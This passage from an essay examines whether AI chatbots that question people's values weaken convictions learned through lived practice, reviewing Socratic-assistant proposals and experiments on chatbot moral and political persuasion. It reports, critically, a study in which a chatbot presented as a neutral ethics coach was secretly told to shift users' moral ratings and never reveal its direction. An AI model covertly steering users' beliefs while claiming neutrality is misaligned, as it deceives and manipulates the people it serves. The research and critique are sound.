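At least one of these claims is false, but logic doesn't determine which. The daughter could give up the general claim, or decide that Linh did wrong after all. She could also remember that it took two people to lift Linh's father at night, which would make the second claim false and leave her conviction intact. If the chatbot asks whether anything was different about Linh's father, it prompts her to look for such details. If it tells her that she is applying a double standard, she is more likely to drop the general claim.

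Finally, the chatbot proposes a principle. It sounds, it says, as though she believes that people should protect their parents' wellbeing as far as they can without sacrificing their own. She agrees, since it would be awkward not to. With two free hours a day, the principle seems to permit the care home, and she has taken the step towards thinner concepts that worried Williams. But she accepted the principle because it sounded reasonable, and she hasn't yet compared it with her other judgments. It might excuse the man with the television, if evenings with his mother made him miserable enough, and she is sure that he abandoned her. A more specific principle, such as "somebody who belongs to her should eat with her every day", would give the daughter more guidance. She might even find it easier to follow if her mother lived in a home two streets away. (Whether she would have lost any moral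 knowledge by then is a separate question.)

In most exchanges where an AI questions a person's values, a general statement conflicts with the person's judgment about a particular case. John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium allows people to revise either one until the two are consistent. A chatbot that always treats the general statement as correct will erode convictions that people hold mainly as judgments about particular cases.

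### A Socratic assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed an assistant that would ask many of these questions. They rejected machines that make moral decisions for people. They also criticised Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, because the user only has to accept or refuse its advice and has little reason to question the values she started with.

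Their assistant would not start from a list of values. The user would answer first and make the final judgment. The assistant would test her answer against the scientific evidence, the meanings of her words and the rules of argument. It would ask, among other things, why she thinks so, whether that is her final reason, what she means by a word, and whether she knows that two of her assertions contradict each other. It would tell her what ethical theorists have said and whether she was departing from common sense or the law. It would also use sensors to warn her if she was too tired or hungry to decide well.

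Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the proposal and put more weight on neutrality. The assistant, now called SocrAI, would be neutral about substantive values, favouring no view of what is good or right. It would be committed to procedural values, namely that users' judgments should be consistent, precise and factually well founded. Lara argues for neutrality on the grounds that a person's values are not really her own if a designer's values have heavily steered her towards them.

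He says that the assistant's objections will often lead people to abandon their earlier beliefs, and that this was also Socrates' essential aim. He also thinks the procedural requirements alone would rule out many widely accepted moral positions.

The design assumes that a sound conviction can meet these requirements, but at least two of them are less neutral than they look. One is the demand for an ultimate criterion. Lara and Deckers imagine a user who defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness, and another because it respects a person regardless of happiness. They want the assistant to ask this user for a higher criterion that makes the two judgments coherent. But the philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties that don't derive from a single principle. If Ross was right, the assistant would be asking for a criterion that doesn't exist. On his view,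 the daughter can owe her mother company because she is her mother, and owe her employer a day's work because she promised it, without inconsistency.

The other is impersonality. Lara holds that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. "She's my mother" does not meet this standard on its own. The daughter could turn it into a reason that does by saying that all people should look after their own parents, and many impartial moral theories would allow this. But that is an extra step that someone who already thinks in terms of everyone's interests doesn't have to take.

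### Mentors from several traditions

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree that an AI should help people think instead of giving them answers, but they object to the AI being neutral. They say the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose a set of AI mentors, each trained in a particular wisdom tradition, so that a user could talk to a virtual Epictetus or Confucius. The mentors would argue with one another and with the user, who would remain in charge of the conversation. Volkman and Gabriels compare this to science, where individual researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on a diverse community to expose their biases.

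They thought people could build the system one mentor at a time, perhaps with technology that already existed. As evidence, they cited a project that trained GPT-3, an early LLM, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook the model's output for his own writing.

This design would suit the daughter in one respect. If she told a Confucian mentor that she would be abandoning her mother, it could reply in terms of filial duty and ask who would sit with her mother in the evenings. She would not first have to justify the idea that children owe their parents something special.

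However, the design relies on traditions that have left plenty of text. Confucians have written a great deal about parents and children, but the daughter's aunts never wrote down what they thought of the cousin. A fishing crew may have firm ideas about what its members owe each other but no writing about them. Training a mentor on convictions like these would be hard, so the people who hold them would have to explain themselves to mentors trained on other traditions.

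Several mentors might also unsettle the daughter more than one neutral assistant would. She would be much like Williams's villagers when somebody comes home and describes how other people live. Volkman and Gabriels accept something like this drawback. They say that a bewildering array of perspectives is liable to make moral improvement harder, and that the conversation may end without an answer. They regard this as part of becoming wiser and deny that there are shortcuts.

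### Recording values one context at a time

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built their chatbot to find out what people value, so that developers could train AI systems accordingly. Their interviewer ran on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and they tried it on 500 Americans. Participants chose one of three messages that a user might send to an AI system:

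- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, because he refuses to do his homework.
- Someone asks what weapons the rioters used on January 6th.

The chatbot then asked what the AI should consider when it replied.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value, unusually, as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, whether it allows the intimacy you value in friendship would count, but whether it is open would not, because that is only a means to an end.

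People don't usually describe their values like this, so the chatbot would usually ask what they paid attention to when they made similar choices. If someone gave a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story about a time they had lived by the value, or about somebody they admired. It then wrote a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants got a card.

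The daughter might do well in an interview like this. She could describe how her mother nursed her grandmother, and her card might include moments when an old woman looks around for a familiar face, or whether a relative is there at mealtimes. That would preserve much more of what she knows than a sentence about wellbeing would.

But a card lists what someone looks for, and it has no obvious place for what she thinks nobody may do. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is murder" as a slogan, and their chatbot looks for a more personal value behind it. They also compare two ways of guiding an AI's answer to the Christian girl: the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" and a participant's criterion, which was to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A secular counsellor could adopt that criterion without accepting any religious authority. Klingefjord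 and colleagues say that conflicts between values are often illusory, mainly because one side's "value" is really something else, such as a slogan. Conflicts may also seem illusory because the format leaves out the claim people were disagreeing about.

In the study's second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories in which fictional people moved from one value to another, and participants said whether those people had become wiser. Their answers produced a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links between them. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and that a convincing story might sway people.

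Around 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and many said they had a better idea of what mattered to them. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not measure anyone's convictions before and after the interview. A participant whose view changed during the interview might have felt just as well represented as one whose view stayed the same.

### Convictions that are hard to put into words

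A procedure that favours people who can explain themselves may not be neutral. Suppose the daughter and a neighbour have equally sound convictions. The neighbour believes old people should decide for themselves where to live. An assistant asks both the same questions in the same tone. The neighbour has a definition and a reason ready because he has often heard people defend choice and consent. The daughter gets stuck on the first two questions. If they both take getting stuck as a sign of a bad conviction, she will lose confidence and he won't, even though the assistant never took sides.

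Volkman and Gabriels describe research that suggests which convictions would suffer most. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who had sex once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most people condemned it and then struggled to explain why. Some may come to accept it after more time and a good argument, but many held on to their view even after repeated failures to justify it. Volkman and Gabriels think that these people come from cultures that don't teach them to articulate reasons based on loyalty, authority or sanctity. Filial duty is partly a matter of loyalty, so the daughter might have the same difficulty. (Haidt's interpretation is controversial. The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues argued in 2015 that many participants did have a reason, because they didn't believe that the act was as harmless as the story made out.)

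Volkman and Gabriels' own proposal doesn't avoid the problem. They would judge a user's progress by the "clarity, cogency, profundity, and sensitivity" of her contributions to the conversation. They also say people who judge an action to be wrong must be able to explain why, so that others can tell how far the judgment is arbitrary or prejudiced.

An assistant has good reason to ask people why they hold their convictions. Some convictions that people pick up at home and cannot defend are prejudices, and it would be strange to want an assistant that never questioned those prejudices. But if someone can't explain a conviction, how much that should count against it depends on how much more often people fail to explain their unsound convictions than their sound ones.

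Suppose that people fail to explain 80% of their unsound inherited convictions and 70% of their sound ones. If the daughter starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her conviction is unsound, failing to explain it should raise that probability to only about 53% (0.8 divided by the sum of 0.8 and 0.7). If people failed to explain only 20% of their sound convictions, the probability would rise to 80%. These numbers are made up, and nobody seems to know the real ones. But even if most prejudices are hard to explain, being hard to explain may be weak evidence of prejudice.

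So an assistant can be neutral between conclusions and still favour some ways of holding them. Designers could reduce this bias. When the assistant asks what a word means, it could accept a well-judged example as an answer. When the user has no more reasons to give, it could ask for a story or a person they admire, as Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot did. It could also tell users that people often know things they can't define. Some bias would probably remain, because the assistant can only work with what people manage to tell it.

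Giving reasons for an attitude might change it even when nobody challenges those reasons. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with expert tasters (an average correlation of about 0.55). Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (about 0.11).

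Wilson thinks this happens because people don't fully know what causes their feelings. When someone asks them for reasons, they think of ones that are plausible and easy to say, then shift their attitude to match. If the daughter says her mother would hate the food, she might start treating the decision as largely about food.

It's hard to know how far this applies to moral convictions, because there is no panel of moral experts that everyone would accept as a standard, as there is with expert tasters for jam. The study also had only around fifty students, and psychologists have failed to replicate many small studies from that period, so the size of the effect may not be reliable. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn reported in 1989 that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly when people knew little about what they were judging. The daughter's experience might therefore protect her, since she has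 watched her family look after old people for years. Someone who had absorbed a family's opinion of care homes without ever seeing anyone nursed might be more vulnerable.

### A trial of Socratic dialogue

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 400 American adults. Half of them spent 12 minutes talking with the LLM GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. In the first four minutes, participants learned the idea and put it into their own words. They then applied it to some scenarios, and in the last four minutes they came up with their own examples. The researchers told the model to keep its replies short and to ask exactly one open-ended Socratic question each time. The other 200 people spent the same time talking to the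 model about American health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Participants rated their agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale before the conversation, after it, and two weeks later. Average humility rose by 0.26 points in the Socratic group and 0.07 in the comparison group, a difference of about 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27). Among the 346 people with complete data, the estimated difference was still 0.19 after two weeks, and the researchers detected no decay in the effect.

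Mahjabin and Baten report a standardised effect of 0.46, which they call moderate. This seems to compare the difference between the groups with how much people's *changes* varied. The difference was only about a quarter of the spread in people's scores before the conversation, which had a standard deviation of 0.76. The researchers also counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, or about 0.78 points. In the Socratic group 14.5% did, compared with 4.5% in the other group, so most people who had the Socratic conversation showed no reliable change.

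The model promoted humility, as the researchers had instructed, but did not push a conclusion about any moral question. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." Someone who has just spent 12 minutes explaining why it is good to revise one's beliefs might give a higher rating without having changed much. Mahjabin and Baten cite evidence that the desire to look good does not unduly influence such questionnaires, and mere politeness would perhaps have worn off within two weeks. But they did not measure how participants behaved when someone disagreed with them.

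It's also unclear whether the questions were responsible, because the trial can't separate the effect of Socratic questioning from that of the staged lesson in humility. Mahjabin and Baten mention an earlier five-week philosophy course that introduced students to intellectual humility without systematically increasing it, and a week-long philosophy summer camp that produced no measurable gain. If philosophical discussion reliably made people humbler, one might have expected both programs to increase humility.

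For the daughter's case, the main limitation is that the researchers measured only general humility, which they distinguish from humility about a specific issue. They did not ask about any particular conviction. A person can become more willing to admit that some of her beliefs are wrong and remain equally sure of each one, just as an accountant can admit that her books probably contain a mistake without doubting any particular entry. Three of the six statements are about openness to new evidence or information. The daughter could agree with all three, visit the home down the road with an open mind, and still be as confident as ever in her concept of abandonment.

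A better test would track particular convictions like hers and people's confidence in them. It could also vary the AI's questions, asking one group mostly for definitions and general principles and another to discuss cases and tell stories. If only the first group lost confidence in their practice-embedded convictions, the choice of questions would be the cause, and designers could change it.

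## How far chatbots move moral judgments

Four recent experiments come closer to testing this. In each, researchers asked people particular moral questions and measured whether a chatbot's arguments changed their answers. Unlike Mahjabin and Baten's chatbot, these chatbots argued for one side, though participants did not always know it.

### A coach with a hidden aim

Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to judge eight acts, including a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act itself, and the other four were about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.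 About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts a third time.

The researchers told the first chatbot to be an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but also to change each participant's rating of the act. If the participant had rated it above 5, the chatbot was to lower the rating by discussing things like the person's motives, the pressure they were under, and whether the damage could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot was to increase it by pointing to foreseeable harm, the duties of a role, or the number of people affected. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was told never to reveal which way it was pushing.

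All 47 people had rated at least one of the discussed acts above 5. The chatbot pushed towards leniency on these acts, and their average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later, a total fall of 0.67 points. Only 26 people had rated any of the discussed acts below 5. The average for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, a total rise of 1.48 points. Across all 47 people, the average for acts they had not discussed fell from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38.

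The push towards strictness therefore seems to have moved people further. But in both directions, the average stayed on the same side of the scale. Most people who thought the manager had done something quite bad probably still thought so afterwards, but less strongly.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, again from 1 to 9, and these ratings moved less reliably. With both directions combined, the researchers found a modest effect straight after the conversation and no detectable effect two weeks later. Punishment ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot had pushed for leniency. When it had pushed for strictness, the rise became significant only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot mentioned immorality but not punishment, and that psychologists regard punishment as a distinct response. Some participants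 may also have learned to describe an act more mildly without changing their minds much. If the daughter rated care homes as less wrong after a conversation but was just as angry with a brother who suggested one, it would be hard to say that her conviction had weakened much.

The researchers also found that participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and concluded that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. This evidence is rather indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering her and still like it. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

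Another limitation is that participants never discussed the control acts with anyone, so the experiment compares talking to a chatbot that pushes for a different rating with not discussing the act. A chatbot that asked about motives and harms without pushing for a change might also have shifted people's ratings. This matters a good deal for the daughter, since most chatbots she might use have no instruction to change her mind about care homes.

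### Regression to the mean

Part of the change might also have happened without any chatbot. Suppose a student's opinion of the manager varies from day to day, so that she is equally likely to rate him 5, 6 or 7, and her average is 6. A researcher looks only at the days when she says 6 or 7, because those are the days when the chatbot pushes her toward a lower rating. Her average on those days is 6.5. When the researcher asks again two weeks later, she is equally likely to say 5, 6 or 7, so her average is 6. Her rating appears to have fallen by half a point, even if nobody has discussed the manager with her.

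Regression to the mean happens whenever someone selects cases because a noisy measurement came out high or low and then measures them again. Teng and colleagues selected cases this way when they used the first rating to determine which way the chatbot pushed. Even without the chatbot, high ratings should drift down and low ones should drift up, the same directions in which it pushed.

The control acts do not automatically correct for regression to the mean. They started at an average of 5.58, compared with 7.48 for the acts that the chatbot pushed down, because they included both high and low ratings. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly move. The researchers' combined measure of persuasion has the same problem. For the discussed acts, they counted both a fall in a high rating and a rise in a low rating as successes for the chatbot. For the control acts,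 they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the score for the discussed acts but mostly cancel out for the control acts.

Teng and colleagues answered this objection in their supplement. To compare like with like, they split the control acts into those participants had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Over the five-minute conversation, the pushed ratings moved significantly more than the matched control ratings in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness), and the matched controls showed no significant change. This is a reasonable answer for the immediate effect. People can remember what they said five minutes ago, so little drift would be expected in that time anyway.

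The reply is less convincing for the two-week effect, which the researchers tested by comparing the second rating with the third. Ratings of the high-rated control acts fell significantly over the two weeks, as regression to the mean would predict, while ratings of the acts that the chatbot had pushed down did not change significantly. The researchers take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But when the control ratings fall later, the gap between the two groups shrinks. For example, ratings of the pushed acts could drop from 7.5 to 7.0 during the conversation and stay there, while ratings of matched control acts stay at 7.5 during the conversation and drift down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. The chatbot's effect would then have disappeared, but the test results would look much like those in the supplement.

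These numbers are invented, and the true gap at two weeks may well have been larger than zero. Testing this would require comparing the change from the first rating to the third for the pushed acts with the same change for control acts that started equally high. The supplement reports separate tests for the two halves of this period, but none for the whole period.

The researchers also say that the effect sizes grew over the two weeks. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered fell by a further 0.17 points after the conversation. But the average control rating fell by the same amount over that period, so the chatbot's arguments need not have become more influential.

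### Rule-based and outcome-based chatbots

Random assignment avoids the problem, because ratings will regress to about the same extent in every group and the difference between the groups will show the chatbots' effect. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used random assignment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which say that people must follow certain moral rules even if breaking them would have better results. The other was utilitarian, and judged actions by how much they add to overall wellbeing.

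In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot before judging it again. They had 6,106 exchanges in total, or about 49 each. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

Neither chatbot adjusted its direction to what the user said at the start. This makes them somewhat more like an ordinary chatbot that brings the same moral outlook to every conversation.

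### How process dissociation works

In the dilemmas, people judge whether it would be appropriate to cause some harm to achieve a result. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes one in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. Someone could smother the baby to save the rest.

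When a dilemma asked whether to kill a baby to save a group of townspeople, psychologists used to count "yes" as the utilitarian answer and "no" as the deontological one. This treats the two outlooks as opposite ends of one scale, but a person might care a great deal about both saving the townspeople and not killing the baby, or very little about either. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes how Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski argued that endorsing one outlook does not necessarily mean rejecting the other, and designed a set of dilemmas to measure the two separately.

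Process dissociation, a method that *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* traces to research on memory, compares situations in which two mental processes favour the same answer with situations in which they favour different ones. Each dilemma therefore comes in two versions. In the incongruent version of the baby case, killing the baby saves the townspeople's lives, so judging by rules and judging by consequences give different answers. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Killing a baby to prevent that breaks the rules and does more harm than good, so both ways of judging reject it.

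The method assumes that people answer in a certain order. With probability U, a person goes by the consequences. She then rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. If she does not go by the consequences, there is a probability D that she rejects the harm simply because it is a harm, and in that case she rejects it in both versions. Otherwise she accepts it in both. Let C be the share of congruent dilemmas in which she rejects the harm, and N the share of incongruent dilemmas in which she does. Then C is U + (1 − U) × D, and N is (1 − U) × D. Rearranging these gives the two equations:

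- U = C − N
- D = N ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 8 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 4 of 10 incongruent ones. Her U is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The table shows two ways she might answer after talking to a chatbot.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| More deontological | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
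| More utilitarian | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In the second row, she has become more reluctant to cause any harm and is no less sensitive to consequences. In the third row, she pays more attention to consequences, but when they don't settle the matter, she is as reluctant to cause harm as before. A simple count of her answers to the incongruent dilemmas would show only which way she had moved.

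(The equations break down for someone who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one. Her U is 1, so calculating D would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to leave out five such people across their two studies.)

### What the two theories did to people's answers

The scores appear to be standardised, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 two weeks later. Each group therefore moved a little over 0.8 standard deviations towards its chatbot's theory and kept roughly three-quarters of the gain. Neither group changed significantly on the other score.

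The first study had no control group, but its two chatbot groups started with similar scores and then diverged, which repetition alone cannot easily explain. A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.63 higher on deontology, and people who used the utilitarian one scored 0.61 higher on utilitarianism. The deontological chatbot also reduced utilitarian scores by 0.60, so its effect may be less selective than the first study suggested.

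Lyu and colleagues think people internalised the arguments instead of complying superficially, since the effects were still there after two weeks. The chatbot was no longer present at the follow-up, which makes mere politeness a less likely explanation. However, participants were judging the same dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who remembered her decision about the baby could repeat it without having become more utilitarian about anything else. If half the follow-up dilemmas had been new, a lasting change in the scores would have been better evidence of a changed outlook.

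They also suggest that utilitarian changes last longer than deontological ones, because the decline between the second and third sessions was statistically significant only for the deontological group. But the two declines, 0.23 and 0.16 points, differ only slightly, and a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another is not enough to show that the groups differ.

### Policy opinions

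In the second study, participants also used seven-point scales to rate 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including freedom of choice about abortion, mandatory vaccination and the use of torture on terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot made participants more deontological, which in turn made them less favourable to nearly all the policies. They had predicted this, reasoning that people who are anxious not to do wrong will prefer to leave things as they are. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

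If these results are right, discussing hypothetical cases about babies with a chatbot can change people's opinions about real laws. But the results come from mediation analysis, which is weaker evidence than a simple comparison between groups. It multiplies the chatbot's effect on people's deontological scores, which was 0.63 standard deviations in this study, by how strongly those scores go with policy opinions among people who had the same treatment. For agreement with abortion freedom, the product was −0.52 points, which implies that people who scored one standard deviation higher on deontology agreed about 0.8 points less.

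The first number is trustworthy as a causal effect because the chatbot was randomly assigned, but the second is only a correlation because people's moral outlooks were not. For example, a strict religious upbringing might make people both more deontological about dilemmas and more opposed to abortion. That would produce the correlation even if nobody's opinion of abortion depended on their answers about dilemmas. The chatbot could then raise everyone's deontological score without changing any opinion about abortion, and multiplying the two numbers would still give about minus half a point.

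A direct comparison would not have this weakness. It would compare average support for abortion freedom between people who used the deontological chatbot and people who used none. If random assignment had produced similar groups and the difference was large, the chatbot would be the likely cause, however it changed people's views. The policy effects that Lyu and colleagues present in their main text are all indirect. Some are also fragile. For restrictions on owning firearms, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on agreement runs from −0.45 to −0.0003, so it barely excludes zero.

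### A single counterargument

People can also change their answers without any conversation. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 130 people in Japan a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against a judgment they had just made. Fifty-six were aged 19 to 28, and 74 were aged 65 to 83.

Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. At first, about 65% of participants thought it appropriate to pull the switch, and 27% thought it appropriate to push the man. Participants then read a counterargument aloud and judged again. This time, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% did in the footbridge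 case.

Older participants reversed their judgments more often than younger ones in both the switch dilemma (39% versus 23%) and the footbridge dilemma (41% versus 32%), although the overall difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Only 12% of the older participants had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so any real difference might be due more to unfamiliarity with the technology than to age.

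A third of people changed sides on a matter of life and death, which is a lot, but a change could be as small as one step on the six-point scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". The experimenter also reminded each participant of their answer, showed them a case against it, and asked them to answer again, which some people might take as a hint to change it. Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a counterargument and none that heard one from a human, and they say the effect may not be specific to AI. They also didn't contact participants later to see whether the new judgments lasted.

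### Beyond two weeks

None of these three studies followed people for more than about two weeks. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis, followed participants for eighteen weeks. Most of the 632 Americans in the study argued briefly with a chatbot that favoured making it legal to buy and sell kidneys. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older model. A control group only wrote a paragraph about their own view on the issue.

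People who had argued with the chatbot became more favourable by a little over half a point on a nine-point scale. Among those still taking part after eighteen weeks, the average was 4.27, up from 3.95 at the start. Sheen treats this as lasting change because the rise is statistically significant. The control group's average hardly moved. However, when Sheen compares the two groups' changes directly in the thesis, the difference is significant immediately and after one week, but not after seven or eighteen weeks.

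The effect may still have been present, since only 350 people remained by the end and a modest difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. The safest reading is that some of the effect lasted for a week and the rest is uncertain. It's also unclear how many participants had thought much about kidney sales before. Sheen expected that most had not, which makes them a poor guide to how long a chatbot's arguments would sway people on something they had believed since childhood.

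### From vignettes to lived convictions

These four experiments make it likely that a chatbot arguing for one side can change what people say about a moral question within minutes, and that part of the change can last for a week or two. They provide much less evidence about practice-embedded convictions, because the researchers did not look for people who shared a way of life or ask about beliefs learned by living in one.

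Teng and colleagues also chose material that made movement easier to find. They started with 80 acts and had a separate group of 42 people rate how immoral each one was and how confident they felt about that rating. They kept the eight acts whose immorality and confidence ratings were closest to the average. These eight had average immorality ratings between 4.6 and 4.9 on the nine-point scale, and average confidence ratings between 3.6 and 5.5. This was sensible, because a rating of 9 has no room to rise. But it means the experiment tested judgments people were not very sure about, whereas the daughter began without any doubt.

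Tamura and colleagues found some evidence that her greater confidence might protect her. In the switch case, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 43% lower odds of reversal. The footbridge case showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, which could have been chance. But older participants were more confident than younger ones in both cases, and they did not reverse less often. Confidence about a trolley problem may also differ from the confidence of somebody who has watched her mother nurse her grandmother.

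The vignettes also leave out most of what a person needs to apply a thick concept. "A father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him" omits whether the son wants to fly, how old he is, and what happens if he refuses. The chatbot had instructions to bring up motives and pressures when trying to lower a rating. A participant who had pictured a bully might then picture a frightened man who had seen his brother lose three jobs, and lower her rating from 8 to 6. She would be rating a different father, so her view of bullying fathers need not have changed. Teng and colleagues describe their results as changes in moral values, but a change in the imagined facts would produce the same numbers. The daughter has much less to imagine. She knows how her mother sounds when she wakes in the night and which neighbour has a key, so a chatbot cannot easily replace her picture of the situation.

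Lyu and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with dilemmas, which require people to accept that the harm will certainly have the stated result and that there is no other way out. Someone may refuse to smother the baby because she doesn't believe that doing so would save anyone. In ordinary life, a large part of moral skill is looking for another way out, such as the daughter asking a cousin to take over on Tuesdays.

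There are also reasons to think her conviction might move more than a vignette rating. She has a motive to change her mind, because the care home would free up her evenings. She also has trouble saying why she believes what she does. She may return to the chatbot every night for a month, while the participants in Hong Kong had five minutes on each act. By the end of that month, the chatbot would have a good deal of information about her and could fit its arguments to her circumstances.

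The daughter's family might then bring her back to her earlier view. If she told her aunts that she was thinking about a home, they would object for weeks. Participants in the experiments returned to lives in which probably nobody mentioned the airline pilot or the baby again, so there was little to reverse the chatbot's effect. People who share a practice keep correcting those who drift away from its convictions, and an experiment on strangers' opinions of strangers leaves this out.

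The studies also mostly measured changes in people's verdicts, which is the simplest of the four things that erosion could mean. Tamura and colleagues asked about confidence before the counterargument but not after it, so even they cannot say how many people kept their judgment but began to doubt it. No one checked whether participants described the acts in different words afterward.

### An experiment on convictions people live by

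A better experiment would start with people who have such convictions. These could be family carers who learned at home that they must look after their parents themselves and who now face a decision about it. Researchers would need to ask how each person came to hold the belief and how she has acted on it, because someone can agree with a statement about filial duty in a questionnaire without ever having lived by it. A second sample from a quite different practice, such as nurses or a fishing crew, would help show whether the results were specific to families.

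Each carer would first state her conviction in her own words. She would then rate how wrong it would be to act against it and how sure she was, and repeat both ratings a week later. Averaging each rating over the two occasions would reduce regression to the mean. She would also sort short but detailed cases into those that count as abandonment and those that don't. Experienced carers from the same community would write the cases, and the researchers would keep some back for later.

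The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups. One group would discuss their decision with an ordinary chatbot that had not been instructed to push them. Another would discuss it for the same length of time with a person from outside their community, to test whether an AI affects people differently than a human outsider does. A third would write about the decision alone, and a fourth would talk to the chatbot about cats and dogs. Having a chatbot secretly push people to change their minds about their own mothers would be hard to justify, so the researchers could study pushing with an unfamiliar vignette instead.

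Each carer should also discuss a vignette, preferably one she rated about as severely as her own conviction. Comparing the two is the most important part of the design. If an ordinary chatbot moved carers' ratings of the vignette by half a point but barely moved their own convictions, the existing studies would be a poor guide to lived convictions. If it moved both equally, there would be much more reason to take those studies as a warning.

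If changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, such an experiment would need about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between them. To detect a quarter-point difference, it would need more than 550 in each group.

After the conversation, all participants would repeat the ratings and sort the cases the researchers had kept back. They would do both again after two weeks and six months, and also say what they had decided about their parent. The researchers should also ask whom else participants had talked to in the meantime. By six months, most participants would have discussed the decision with their families, and some would have changed their minds back.

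## What experiments on political attitudes add

Studies of political persuasion already use samples large enough for an experiment like that. Their participants mostly rated policies, and a person may hold an opinion about rail fares much more loosely than the daughter holds hers about care homes. But these studies give fairly precise estimates of how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions and how much of that shift remains months later. They also offer some evidence about what makes the chatbot persuasive.

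### How far people move

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an LLM for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the LLMs to argue for a particular stance. Across 707 issues and 19 models, people in the average condition ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to that stance than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

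A shift of 9.4 points out of 100 would be about three-quarters of a point on the nine-point scale that Teng and colleagues used. Their participants moved by 0.5 or 1.25 points, depending on the direction of the push, though these figures are not corrected for regression to the mean. So the shifts in their small study were about the size one would expect from the large one.

GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

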